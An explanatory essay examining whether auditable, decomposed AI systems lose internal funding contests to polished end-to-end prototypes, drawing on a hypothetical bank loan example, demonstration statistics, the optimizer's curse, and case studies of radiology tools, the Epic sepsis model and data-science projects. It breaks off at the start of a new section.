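# Why and when auditable AI systems lose to impressive prototypes inside organizations

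## Auditable designs, end-to-end prototypes and how a company chooses

A company that wants AI to do a piece of office work can usually build the system in more than one way. In a decomposed design, engineers split the task into steps, each with a defined job and an output that someone can check. An end-to-end system turns the raw input into a finished result with no separately checkable steps. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have made end-to-end systems very quick to build. One good prompt can be enough for a prototype, an early version that shows the task can be done.

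An auditable system is one whose inputs, steps and reasons a reviewer can check after the fact. Banks, insurers and hospitals have obvious reasons to want such systems. But one plausible, unproven hypothesis is that when projects within an organization compete for money, staff and permission to deploy, auditable systems tend to lose to prototypes whose output looks better but whose workings nobody can check.

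### Two teams and a loan file

Suppose a bank wants AI to read small-business loan files and recommend a decision. Each file contains tax returns, bank statements, a few years of accounts and the owner's description of the business. Two teams want to build the system.

Team A builds a system with five steps and logs each one. A language model extracts the figures, and a program checks each figure against the page it came from. Ordinary code computes ratios, such as cash flow to debt payments. A scorecard, which assigns points to each ratio, turns the ratios into a recommendation. A language model then drafts the reasons. Team B gives the whole file to a single frontier model, one of the most capable available, and prompts it to write a polished recommendation.

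The example is realistic. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists extracting data from tax forms and bank statements, analyzing borrowers' accounts and drafting credit memorandums among the uses of generative AI in lending. Team A's design resembles a real corporate credit system, described in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), that finds relevant passages for credit analysts and stores the candidate passages, filtering decisions and scores behind its outputs.

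*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) is closer to Team B. Its researchers trained five language models to help human underwriters decide on small-business loans. Three experts then judged the decisions along with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has produced its output. The reports averaged about 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, so the task was much smaller than reading a loan file.

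### Decomposed, interpretable and logged are different things

People often run these three properties together. A design can have any one of them without the others.

A system's architecture is decomposed if it has intermediate steps that someone can check separately. Team A's system has such steps and Team B's does not. The research organization Ought draws a related distinction between supervising a system's process and supervising its outcomes.

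Interpretability concerns the calculation inside a model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define a black-box model as a formula that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. An interpretable model obeys constraints suited to the field it is used in, which make it easier for people to understand. For tabular data, they generally prefer models whose full calculation a person can follow, such as a short decision tree.

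Such a model can be easy to audit even without a pipeline around it. Rudin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a proprietary formula that predicts who will reoffend and influences bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States. COMPAS can require more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them affect the outcome. Yet it seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses only a couple of variables. An auditor could read that whole tree, work out any prediction by hand and check the two or three entries that produced it.

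Some models fall between a single model and a set of separate parts. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) presents a lending model that resembles a small neural network but can be divided into subscales, each with its own meaning.

A pipeline of opaque models can be very hard to audit, even with complete records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three AI agent systems (systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task) and recorded every step's inputs, outputs and tool use. They asked automated methods to name the component responsible and the decisive step, the point at which failure became inevitable. Given the full record and the correct answer to the original task, the best method that did not rerun the system named the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time.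 Letting a method rerun the system from suspect points raised step accuracy to 33%. Without each step's inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy was 17%.

Part of the trouble is that the decisive step is hard to identify, even for people. The human experts who labeled the failures agreed only moderately about it before they conferred, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. The components in these systems also reason and communicate mostly in free-form text. Team A's pipeline is much more constrained. If the extracted revenue differs from the tax return, the checking step should catch the mismatch. But two of Team A's five steps are still black-box models, and the drafting step could produce fluent reasons that have little to do with the points on the scorecard, so someone has to check the reasons too.

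Logging only means keeping a record, so either team can do it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the audit trail as a layer that developers can add to existing workflows with few code changes. Logging also adds little delay. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a median of only 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's actions before they run and writing a tamper-evident record of them. Team B could store the file, the prompt, the model version and the output for every loan. A reviewer would then know what went in and what came out, but would still have no intermediate result to check.

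A log can also record too little to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database, where the log records that a query took place but omits its contents and the data it returned. They say an audit has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They prove that one field missing from the log's format can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log holds. If the bank requires an underwriter to approve every exception to its lending policy, but Team A's log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether anyone followed the rule.

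### The stages of the contest

Companies skip some stages of an internal competition and repeat others. At the example bank it runs as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Staff propose uses for AI | The head of small-business lending |
| Demonstration | Each team shows its system on a few files, usually ones it picked | The executives in the room, informally |
| Funding | The bank commits money and staff to a full build | The sponsor and an investment committee |
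| Pilot | Some loan officers try the system on real files for a limited time | The loan officers' manager |
| Review | Validators, lawyers and security staff look for problems | Model risk management, which can block the system |
| Production | The system handles routine files, and someone is responsible for the results | The executive who runs lending operations |

The sponsor is the executive who backs a project and shares the credit or blame. Model risk management is a bank's process for listing, validating, approving and monitoring its models. Validation assesses whether a model is sound, performs as expected and suits its use.

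The early and late decisions are mostly made by different people, and nobody at the demonstration has to answer for a bad loan. The validators probably have more use for an audit trail than anyone else at the bank, but they do most of their work after the bank has spent much of the money. This order is a large part of why the hypothesis is plausible. It is not decisive, because a sponsor who has seen a review end an earlier project may ask about the audit trail at the start.

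The idea stage may even favor Team A, whose proposal is the familiar one at a bank that has long used scorecards. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative AI greatly increases the number of ideas, and that overloaded evaluators fall back on rules of thumb that put novel ideas at a disadvantage.

For the funding stage there is an unusually candid account from inside a company. Provost and Ipeirotis (2026), in *AI Strategy*, describe how the real-estate brokerage Compass chose among AI products in 2019. One candidate flagged which of an agent's contacts were likely to sell their homes. Another predicted how long a home would stay on the market at a given asking price. Both had smart champions, and a simple estimate of return on investment could not separate them. The company built the first product, which went on to account for nine figures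 in annual commission revenue, and shelved the pricing tool. The method that Provost and Ipeirotis used rates three things separately:

*expected return ∝ (value if successful × likelihood of success) ÷ investment required*

The ratings are coarse, from Low to Very High, and the likelihood of success is rated no higher than its weakest factor. A product that users will not trust, or that raises regulatory concerns, rates low even if the technology works well. When the likelihood is uncertain, a team can propose a small study, a proof of concept or a pilot before anyone commits to the full cost.

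Auditability enters this formula only through its effects on two other terms. Team A's checks and logs should make the system more likely to pass review, but they also increase the investment. A committee that thinks ahead to the review will mark Team B down for a recommendation that nobody can verify. But if the committee has just watched two demonstrations and is comparing budgets, it may notice only that Team A wants more money.

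Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US banking agencies, validation generally comes before a model's first use, though an urgent business need can justify using the model earlier with extra controls. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI, so the example bank would have to decide for itself how closely to examine Team B's system.

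### Three ways to lose

A project can lose by getting no funding, by failing its pilot, or by passing the pilot and never reaching production. These outcomes have different causes, but people often say auditable systems "lose" without distinguishing them.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, separate non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. They reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports for the reasons behind such decisions, then gathered real cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. Several of these reasons fit one kind of loss better than the others. Weak sponsorship from leadership can leave a project without funding. Poor performance or low adoption among trial users can end a pilot. Liability worries, regulatory compliance and trouble fitting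 the system into existing processes can stop a project that has already worked in trials. Chappidi and Singh also found that the motives in real cases were often unrelated to ethics, although research on responsible AI focuses mostly on ethical risk.

The two teams could easily lose at different stages. Suppose Team B's demonstration wins the funding over Team A, but the validators then block its system because they can't trace its recommendations. Anyone counting only funding decisions would record a win for the end-to-end prototype, even though the bank has no system in production.

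A system can also lose for good reasons. Provost and Ipeirotis think Compass was right to shelve its pricing tool, although they helped make the decision and write with hindsight. Chappidi and Singh point out that abandoning a system can be a good result when it doesn't work or lacks the resources it needs. If Team A's pipeline misreads a third of the files, the bank should drop it even though it keeps logs.

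### What would settle the question

Good evidence for the hypothesis would be pairs of projects on the same task in which managers usually funded the end-to-end system, even though the auditable one cost about the same and performed at least as well in an independent test. The evidence would be stronger if managers changed their minds after seeing error rates from randomly chosen files, because that would indicate that the demonstration had driven their original choice.

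The hypothesis would be doubtful if auditable systems won at least half of such pairs. It would also be doubtful if they lost only when they were less accurate, slower or more expensive, since managers would then just be picking the better product. If end-to-end prototypes get funded but seldom pass the pilot and the review, the hypothesis holds for funding but not for production.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found structured workflows, in which designers fix the sequence of tasks in advance, in 16 of 20 deployed cases. That count can't by itself show how auditable designs fare against prototypes, because the sample excludes designs that were never deployed. Reaching production is uncommon for any design. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), only 25% of surveyed leaders said their organization had moved 40% or more of its AI experiments into production.

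A limited search found no study that directly counts or compares contests between auditable and end-to-end designs inside organizations, which fits Chappidi and Singh's complaint that researchers have paid little attention to decisions before deployment. The closest evidence is indirect. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies about how they negotiate interpretability with colleagues, but it does not tally which designs won. The Compass case is a choice between two products, not between two designs for one product. The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a public contest in 2018, asked entrants to build a complicated black-box model and explain it. One team submitted a fully interpretable model instead, as the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* recounts. This is a single example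 of a brief that assumed a black box would be used.

The closest comparison to Team A against Team B is a laboratory study that involved no managers. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, created 635 synthetic applications for small-business insurance and an underwriting guidebook. GPT-5.2 decided in one pass whether to accept, reject or refer each application, and got 77.6% right. A pipeline using the same model, with separate stages for routing, finding missing facts and checking multi-step rules, got 86.5% right. The gap was somewhat wider with the weaker GPT-4o mini, which got 73.4% right in one pass and 85.1% in the pipeline.

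The comparison was not quite even, because only the pipeline could consult outside data about the business. Unlike Team A's pipeline, it also used language models at every stage and had no scorecard. The pattern of errors still matters for the hypothesis, because an audience that watched both systems handle a few clear-cut applications would have had almost no way to tell them apart. Each design scored about 91% on applications that plainly met the rules or plainly broke one of them. The gap was widest where a decisive fact was missing and unobtainable, so that the right answer was to refer the case to a human. The pipeline scored 84.3% on those applications and the single model 56.7%.

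## What a demonstration reveals and what it hides

Executives who watch a demonstration are using a few files to estimate how the system will do on thousands of others, though people seldom treat this as measurement. The estimate is noisy because the sample is small, and biased if the builders picked the files. Noise can make the better system lose whatever its design, so it can't explain why auditable systems in particular would lose. Bias could explain it if it favors end-to-end systems.

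### Five clean cases

Suppose Team B's system handles 90% of loan files correctly, and the team demonstrates it to executives on five files drawn at random. The system gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the executives see at least one error about two times in five. A system that handles only 80% of files correctly gets all five right with probability 0.33, so a demonstration without errors does little to distinguish the two systems.

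The executives have to reason in reverse, from five successes to how often the system might still fail. At 95% confidence, the usual approach rules out only failure rates that would give five straight successes less than a 5% chance. A system that fails 45% of the time would get five random cases right with probability 0.55⁵, or just over 5%, so five successes cannot rule it out.

For larger samples there is a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* clean random cases, the highest failure rate that the evidence cannot exclude is about 3/*n*. The borderline failure rate *p* satisfies

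*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If no case fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% after 30 cases, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. The shortcut overstates the limit for very small samples (it gives 60% for five cases) and applies only when no case has failed. One failure among 100 cases raises the limit from 3% to nearly 5%.

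Comparing two systems is harder still. In the underwriting experiment described earlier, the staged pipeline beat the single model by about 9 percentage points, which is a large difference for an insurer. But if each design had faced its own five random applications, the pipeline would have got more right only about half the time, tied about a third of the time, and lost about a fifth of the time.

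### How the worse project wins

A simple model shows how this affects a funding decision. Team A's system has a true value of 70 and Team B's has a true value of 65, on a scale that covers everything the bank cares about. Each demonstration produces a score equal to the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The committee funds the system with the higher score.

Team A scores 5 points more on average, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so Team B wins 36% of the time. This assumes fairly mild noise. If value meant the percentage of files handled correctly, a score based on five files would have a standard deviation of about 20 points, and Team B would win 43% of the time.

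Now suppose Team B picks files that suit its system and gains 10 points, while Team A shows files without selecting them. Team B then wins 64% of the time.

A careful executive might ask to see more cases. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it from 10 points to 2 takes 25 times as many cases. Whether the extra cases help depends on where they come from.

| Standard deviation of the error | Team B wins, random cases | Team B wins, hand-picked cases |
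|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36% | 64% |
| 2 points | 4% | 96% |

A larger sample nearly eliminates the mistake if the cases are random, but makes it nearly certain if they are hand-picked in the same way as before, because the committee is then measuring the wrong thing very precisely.

The weak point of this model is its assumption that only Team B gains from hand-picking. Team A can choose its files too, and if both teams gain equally, the tilt cancels out. There is some reason to expect Team B to gain more, because checks and intermediate steps help mostly on messy files. In the underwriting experiment, the two designs did about equally well on clear-cut applications. Showing only those would have added about 13 points to the single model's score and less than 5 to the pipeline's, a net tilt of about 9 points toward the end-to-end design. That is close to the 10 assumed here, but it would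 only have brought the two designs level. The single model would have needed some other advantage, perhaps more polished prose, to come out ahead.

### The optimizer's curse

Even honest demonstrations can lead to disappointment. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. A high estimate can come from high value or from good luck, and choosing the highest one selects for both.

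In the two-team example, when neither team hand-picks its files, the winning score averages 73.5 but the winner's true value averages 68.2. The bank should therefore expect a drop of about 5 points between the demonstration and real use, even though nobody exaggerated. The average drop is about 4 points when Team A wins and about 7 when Team B wins, because Team B's project is weaker and needs more luck to win. If Team B hand-picks its files, the expected drop across all outcomes rises to nearly 12 points.

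Having more candidates also inflates the winner's estimate. If three options have the same true value, the highest estimate exceeds it by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With thirty options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. A bank that funds the most impressive of thirty prototypes should therefore expect a bigger disappointment than a bank that chooses from three.

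Real differences between the options weaken the curse, but slowly. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures for three options, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper had 0.22) and the best option wins 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment nearly vanishes and the best option wins 98% of the time.

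*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, points out that the curse makes the highest scorer's estimate too optimistic but does not make funding it a bad decision. If all the scores are equally noisy and nobody has skewed them, the highest scorer is still the best choice. People who read the pilot results should expect the pilot to fall somewhat short of the demonstration, and such a shortfall is weak evidence that the builders oversold the system.

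The choice itself can change when some scores are noisier than others. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose that projects of this kind are usually worth about 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Team B scores 80 in a demonstration with an error of 10. The prior and the demonstration are equally reliable, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at 70. Team A scores only 74, but in a larger test with an error of 2, so its best estimate is 73.5 and it should win despite the lower score. This correction assumes that errors average out to zero, so it does not remove most of the bias from hand-picked cases. Someone also still has to choose the prior.

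Researchers make a similar mistake. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers in *Management Science* that used data to design a better decision policy and then estimated the improvement. In 53 of them, the estimate relied on a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. In those 35, any model error that made a decision look good during optimization also made it look good in the evaluation.

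Bastani and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities, with no policy able to raise employment above the level of random assignment. The standard method still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for actual refugee assignment range from 22% to 75%. Some of those gains may be real, since one of the original teams has started on estimates that avoid the flaw, and its preliminary results look promising. But an accurate model is not enough reason to trust a business case. Bastani and colleagues showed that accuracy, stability, good calibration and separate evaluation data do not prevent the problem, even in combination.

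The benefits of auditable systems can be inflated too. Thirty-five of the 53 papers used simple statistical models, and only five used black-box machine learning. Team A could choose the best of a dozen scorecards and quote an inflated benefit as easily as Team B could with a dozen prompts.

### Five radiology tools

Published accuracy figures are usually less noisy than a demonstration because they rest on far more cases, but they can still mislead. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) found this in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, a study of how a large US hospital chose AI tools. From January to November 2019, they observed 23 managers in the radiology department, sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The managers were physicians trained in radiology, most of whom still read scans daily or weekly, so they were far better placed to judge the tools than most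 executives at an AI demonstration.

They began with a number called the AUC. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has a condition than to one who doesn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Five tools had figures good enough to earn a trial. (The brain tumor figures use a similar measure, suited to outlines.)

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Where the correct answers came from | After the pilot |
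|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor outlines on MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Moved forward |
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Moved forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Moved forward |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93, beating radiologists by 0.11 | Biopsies within 120 days | Unclear |
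| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88, beating experts by about 0.05 | Pathology, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | Unclear |

The managers questioned these numbers, asking who had supplied the correct answers and how experienced those people were. Then they ran pilots on the hospital's own cases, with answers from its own experts. None of the five tools met expectations. When a colleague projected the brain tumor tool's outlines on a screen, one manager called them "atrocious" because the tool had included half the scalp and missed the important parts of the tumor.

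The search for an explanation led to the "ground truth" labels, the answers that a machine-learning model learns from and that its developers score it against. On some tasks the people who supplied the labels had worked with much less information than a doctor would use. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, describe a breast cancer tool whose developers had asked a panel of radiologists to judge a single mammogram, the same input the model received. The developers called this an apples-to-apples comparison, and the tool beat every expert. But radiologists normally compare a mammogram with earlier images, and the field regards skipping that step as malpractice. The tool had beaten doctors whom the test had prevented from doing their job properly. (The two publications do not quite agree about the labels. The 2021 paper's summary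 of its mammogram tool lists biopsies, although its text also describes labelers who saw only the current image.)

For much of this work, nobody knows the right answer. Experts disagree about a child's bone age, and the same expert may give a different answer on another day. Neuroradiologists have several standards for the edge of a brain tumor, and these give different outlines. So the bone age tool's impressive score of 0.989 measures how well it agrees with three particular radiologists. If they were all wrong in the same direction, the tool could score highly by making the same error.

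The same doubt applies to the pilots. The hospital judged the bone age tool against the average of two of its own radiologists, and the brain tumor tool against one senior neuroradiologist. Some of the poor results may only have meant that the hospital's experts disagreed with the developers' experts. One manager said, "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" The study is therefore strong evidence that the reported figures failed to predict what managers would think of the tools in a trial, but weaker evidence about how accurate the tools were.

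Despite the disappointment, the managers moved ahead with the bone age and brain tumor tools, partly because their existing methods were so unreliable. One said almost anything would be an improvement on the way they measured tumors. They could tolerate false alarms from the chest tool because it only set the order in which doctors read scans. Only the two breast cancer tools were left in doubt, although they had the firmest labels on paper. Lebovitz and colleagues report that managers chose to work with the hospital's data scientists on a new breast cancer tool with better labels.

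All five tools used neural networks, so the study doesn't compare an auditable design with an end-to-end one, but it does suggest a problem with measuring accuracy at the bank. If Team B reports that its recommendations match those of past underwriters 95% of the time, it has measured agreement with the underwriters, including their mistakes. Team A has the same difficulty with its final recommendation, but its first step extracts figures from documents, where the correct answer is printed on the page. Splitting a task into steps can produce intermediate results that can be checked against a real ground truth.

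### The Epic sepsis model

A larger and better-measured example comes from Epic Systems, a leading vendor of electronic health records. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

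*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital system. At the alert level used in the study, the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. An alert could have helped most with the sepsis patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of these patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

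The labels explain much of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model can score well on that test by recognizing patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a different definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two groups had defined sepsis and its timing differently. That's fair, but a hospital buys the tool to get a warning before its doctors notice sepsis.

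The problem is uneven across Epic's other models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies with more than 2.3 million patients in total.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
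| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Two of the six held up almost perfectly, so marking down every vendor's figure by a standard amount would be a mistake. The averages also hide big differences between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in one network, the sepsis model scored from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. It did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavorable results, in which case the outside figures are also too high.

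Epic has since improved the sepsis model a good deal, releasing a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 there. Those figures leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the new model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count.

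A good AUC can also hide a heavy workload. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. The model caught 25 of them, but it also flagged about 17% of the other 959, producing roughly 160 false alarms. An executive who watched the model correctly flag a few sick patients would not learn how many false alarms came with them.

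The AUC that a vendor could truthfully quote still depends on how sepsis is labelled and which predictions are counted. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so that its scores could not affect treatment. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three established definitions of sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactic acid test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis. Counting only predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not cause a similar drop.

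This history fits the hypothesis only in part. The first version was a form of logistic regression, a weighted sum that a reviewer could have followed if Epic had not kept the weights proprietary. The second version combines many decision trees and is harder to follow, but it beat the first at all four health systems. Local tuning and better labels probably account for some of that, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of model is better. The case is better evidence of how long a flattering figure can last, because more than 100 organizations were still using the first version as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan result.

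These tools also differ from the bank's two systems because they produce scores or image labels, which can be evaluated with an AUC or a similar measure. Written loan recommendations have no equally standard measure, so the builders of the bank's systems have even more freedom to decide what counts as a success.

### What a cheap demonstration can establish

Despite all this, demonstrations are useful. They cost very little, and they answer one question well: can the task be done at all?

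Five random cases handled without error can separate a workable idea from a hopeless one, but they are nearly useless for ranking two workable ones. Suppose the executives suspect that no model can read a loan file, and that any attempt would succeed on perhaps 10% of files. Five correct results in a row are 9⁵, or about 59,000, times more likely if the model can handle 90% of files than if it can handle 10%, which should convince almost anyone. But the same five results are only 1.8 times more likely from a system that is right 90% of the time than from one that is right 80% of the time.

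A demonstration reveals even less when the builders hand-pick the examples. If a system succeeds on 10% of files, its builders need to try only about 50 to find five successes to show. The audience still learns that the system can succeed on some files, which may be news, but learns almost nothing about how often it does.

Managers at the hospital used the reported figures mainly as an easy first filter for deciding which tools to pilot, and the pilots exposed the problems before the hospital put the tools into routine use. A misleading figure does limited harm when it leads only to a trial. At the example bank, a misleading demonstration leads to a full build, so the same error does much more harm.

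A successful demonstration by Team B may also be weaker evidence for its design than the audience assumes. If a single model can read a loan file and write a sound recommendation, a model of the same quality can probably handle the extraction and drafting steps in Team A's pipeline. The demonstration would give the executives good reason to believe that AI can do the work, but not to prefer Team B's system over Team A's.

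## How managers weigh explanations against results

Five correct files are evidence only if someone in the room would have noticed a wrong one and the committee is judging the systems by their results. The committee might instead insist on knowing how a system reaches its recommendations, which should help Team A. Or it might accept a convincing explanation in place of results, which could help either team.

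### Two projects at one company

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes how business staff made such judgments at a large US e-commerce and media company. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes.

One project was at a subsidiary that finds people with poor credit who want car loans and sells these leads to lenders and dealers. The subsidiary wanted to predict which leads would get a loan. Credit scores mattered a lot, but it had them for only about 100,000 of its million leads, and only as ranges. Because lenders usually approved people with scores above 500, a data scientist trained a neural network to predict which leads were above that line. The range from 476 to 525 included scores on both sides of the line, and none of his attempts to handle the leads in that range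 worked well. He eventually deleted them, and the network reached 76% accuracy.

The 76% figure is weaker than it sounds. It is the share of leads the network placed above 500 that were above 500. If 70% of all leads were above 500, a model that placed every lead there would score 70%. The figure also does not cover leads near 500, which the subsidiary would keep receiving.

The business team disliked the numbers and could not tell how the network produced them. The data scientist explained the algorithm in general terms but could not say why it placed one lead above the line and another below it. The head of data science proposed a pilot so that the team could judge the network by its results in the field, but the business team refused. Passi and Jackson attribute the refusal to the missing explanation, though the business side's project manager also told them, "We didn't like the numbers."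 The case is good evidence that opacity can help stop a black-box model, but weaker evidence that it would have stopped an excellent one. An account of the network's reasons would not have exposed the deleted leads either, because finding them required asking how the data scientist had tested the network.

The other project, at a subsidiary that sells online services to businesses such as dental and veterinary practices, aimed to predict which customers would cancel. The data scientists built two models. Only about 20% of the customers flagged by one model, and about 30% of those flagged by the other, were about to leave. One business analyst had expected 80% or 90%. The data scientists stopped labeling customers as likely or unlikely to cancel and ranked them by risk instead, partly to draw attention away from the 30% figure.

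They presented the results to two business analysts, along with a list of the features that had most influenced the models, such as how much a customer used the platform. The head of data science asked whether the results matched their gut feeling. "Definitely!" one said. "These are things we already focus on." Within minutes both analysts had called the results useful. Performance figures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at any individual customer's account. The analysts agreed to run a pilot.

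Almost any list of factors could have passed this test, because a match with what staff already believed counted in the models' favor and a mismatch could be treated as a discovery. When one analyst asked why a factor he considered important was missing from the top ten, the data team's project manager suggested that the business might already be managing it so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. On another project, however, business staff rejected a model whose results matched their existing beliefs completely and so gave them no new information.

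The pilot may still have been a good decision. If 5% of customers cancel, a list on which 30% cancel contains six times as many cancelling customers as a random list of the same length. But the analysts did not make that comparison in the meeting.

Both cancellation models combined many decision trees, so they were hard to follow too. A one-page list helped them get a pilot, while the neural network did not get a pilot. The two cases show that an explanation can persuade people without verifying anything. They can't show how often either outcome happens, because Passi and Jackson chose them to illustrate problems of trust. At the bank, a committee that demands an explanation does not necessarily favor Team A, because Team B can produce a list of key factors in a few minutes.

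### When people have to choose

Surveys suggest that people value both accuracy and interpretability, but tend to prefer accuracy when they can't have both. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 members of the public. In one, 261 Americans rated how important it was that an AI be explainable when its accuracy was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average stayed above 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5.

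In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable AI that was "not at all accurate". The decisions included allocating vaccines, reviewing insurance claims and hiring. On average, participants leaned toward accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. In the earlier studies, people had rated explainability most important under those same conditions.

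The preference for accuracy was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the slider's midpoint, and the effect of higher stakes was even smaller. The slider also made accuracy hard to give up, because an AI that is never accurate is useless however clear it is. Nussberger and colleagues add that their instructions defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

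*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 people who deliberated for five days and then voted among three AI systems. The jurors favored accuracy in healthcare, but in the other settings they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more.

Managers could also favor a black-box model over an interpretable one that is at least as accurate. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment at a multinational fashion company. Employees decided how many products to send to each store, with recommendations from either an interpretable algorithm or an uninterpretable one that performed about as well. When they felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted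 more of the uninterpretable algorithm's recommendations and did the task better with it.

DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 people at the company and suggested two reasons. Employees overruled the interpretable algorithm because they overestimated how well they understood it, which the researchers call "overconfident troubleshooting". They may also have trusted the uninterpretable one because respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The study supports the hypothesis better than the surveys do, because the employees were doing their real jobs and the algorithms were about equally good. But the participants were deciding whether to follow a recommendation, not which system to fund.

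### Seeing the workings and missing the error

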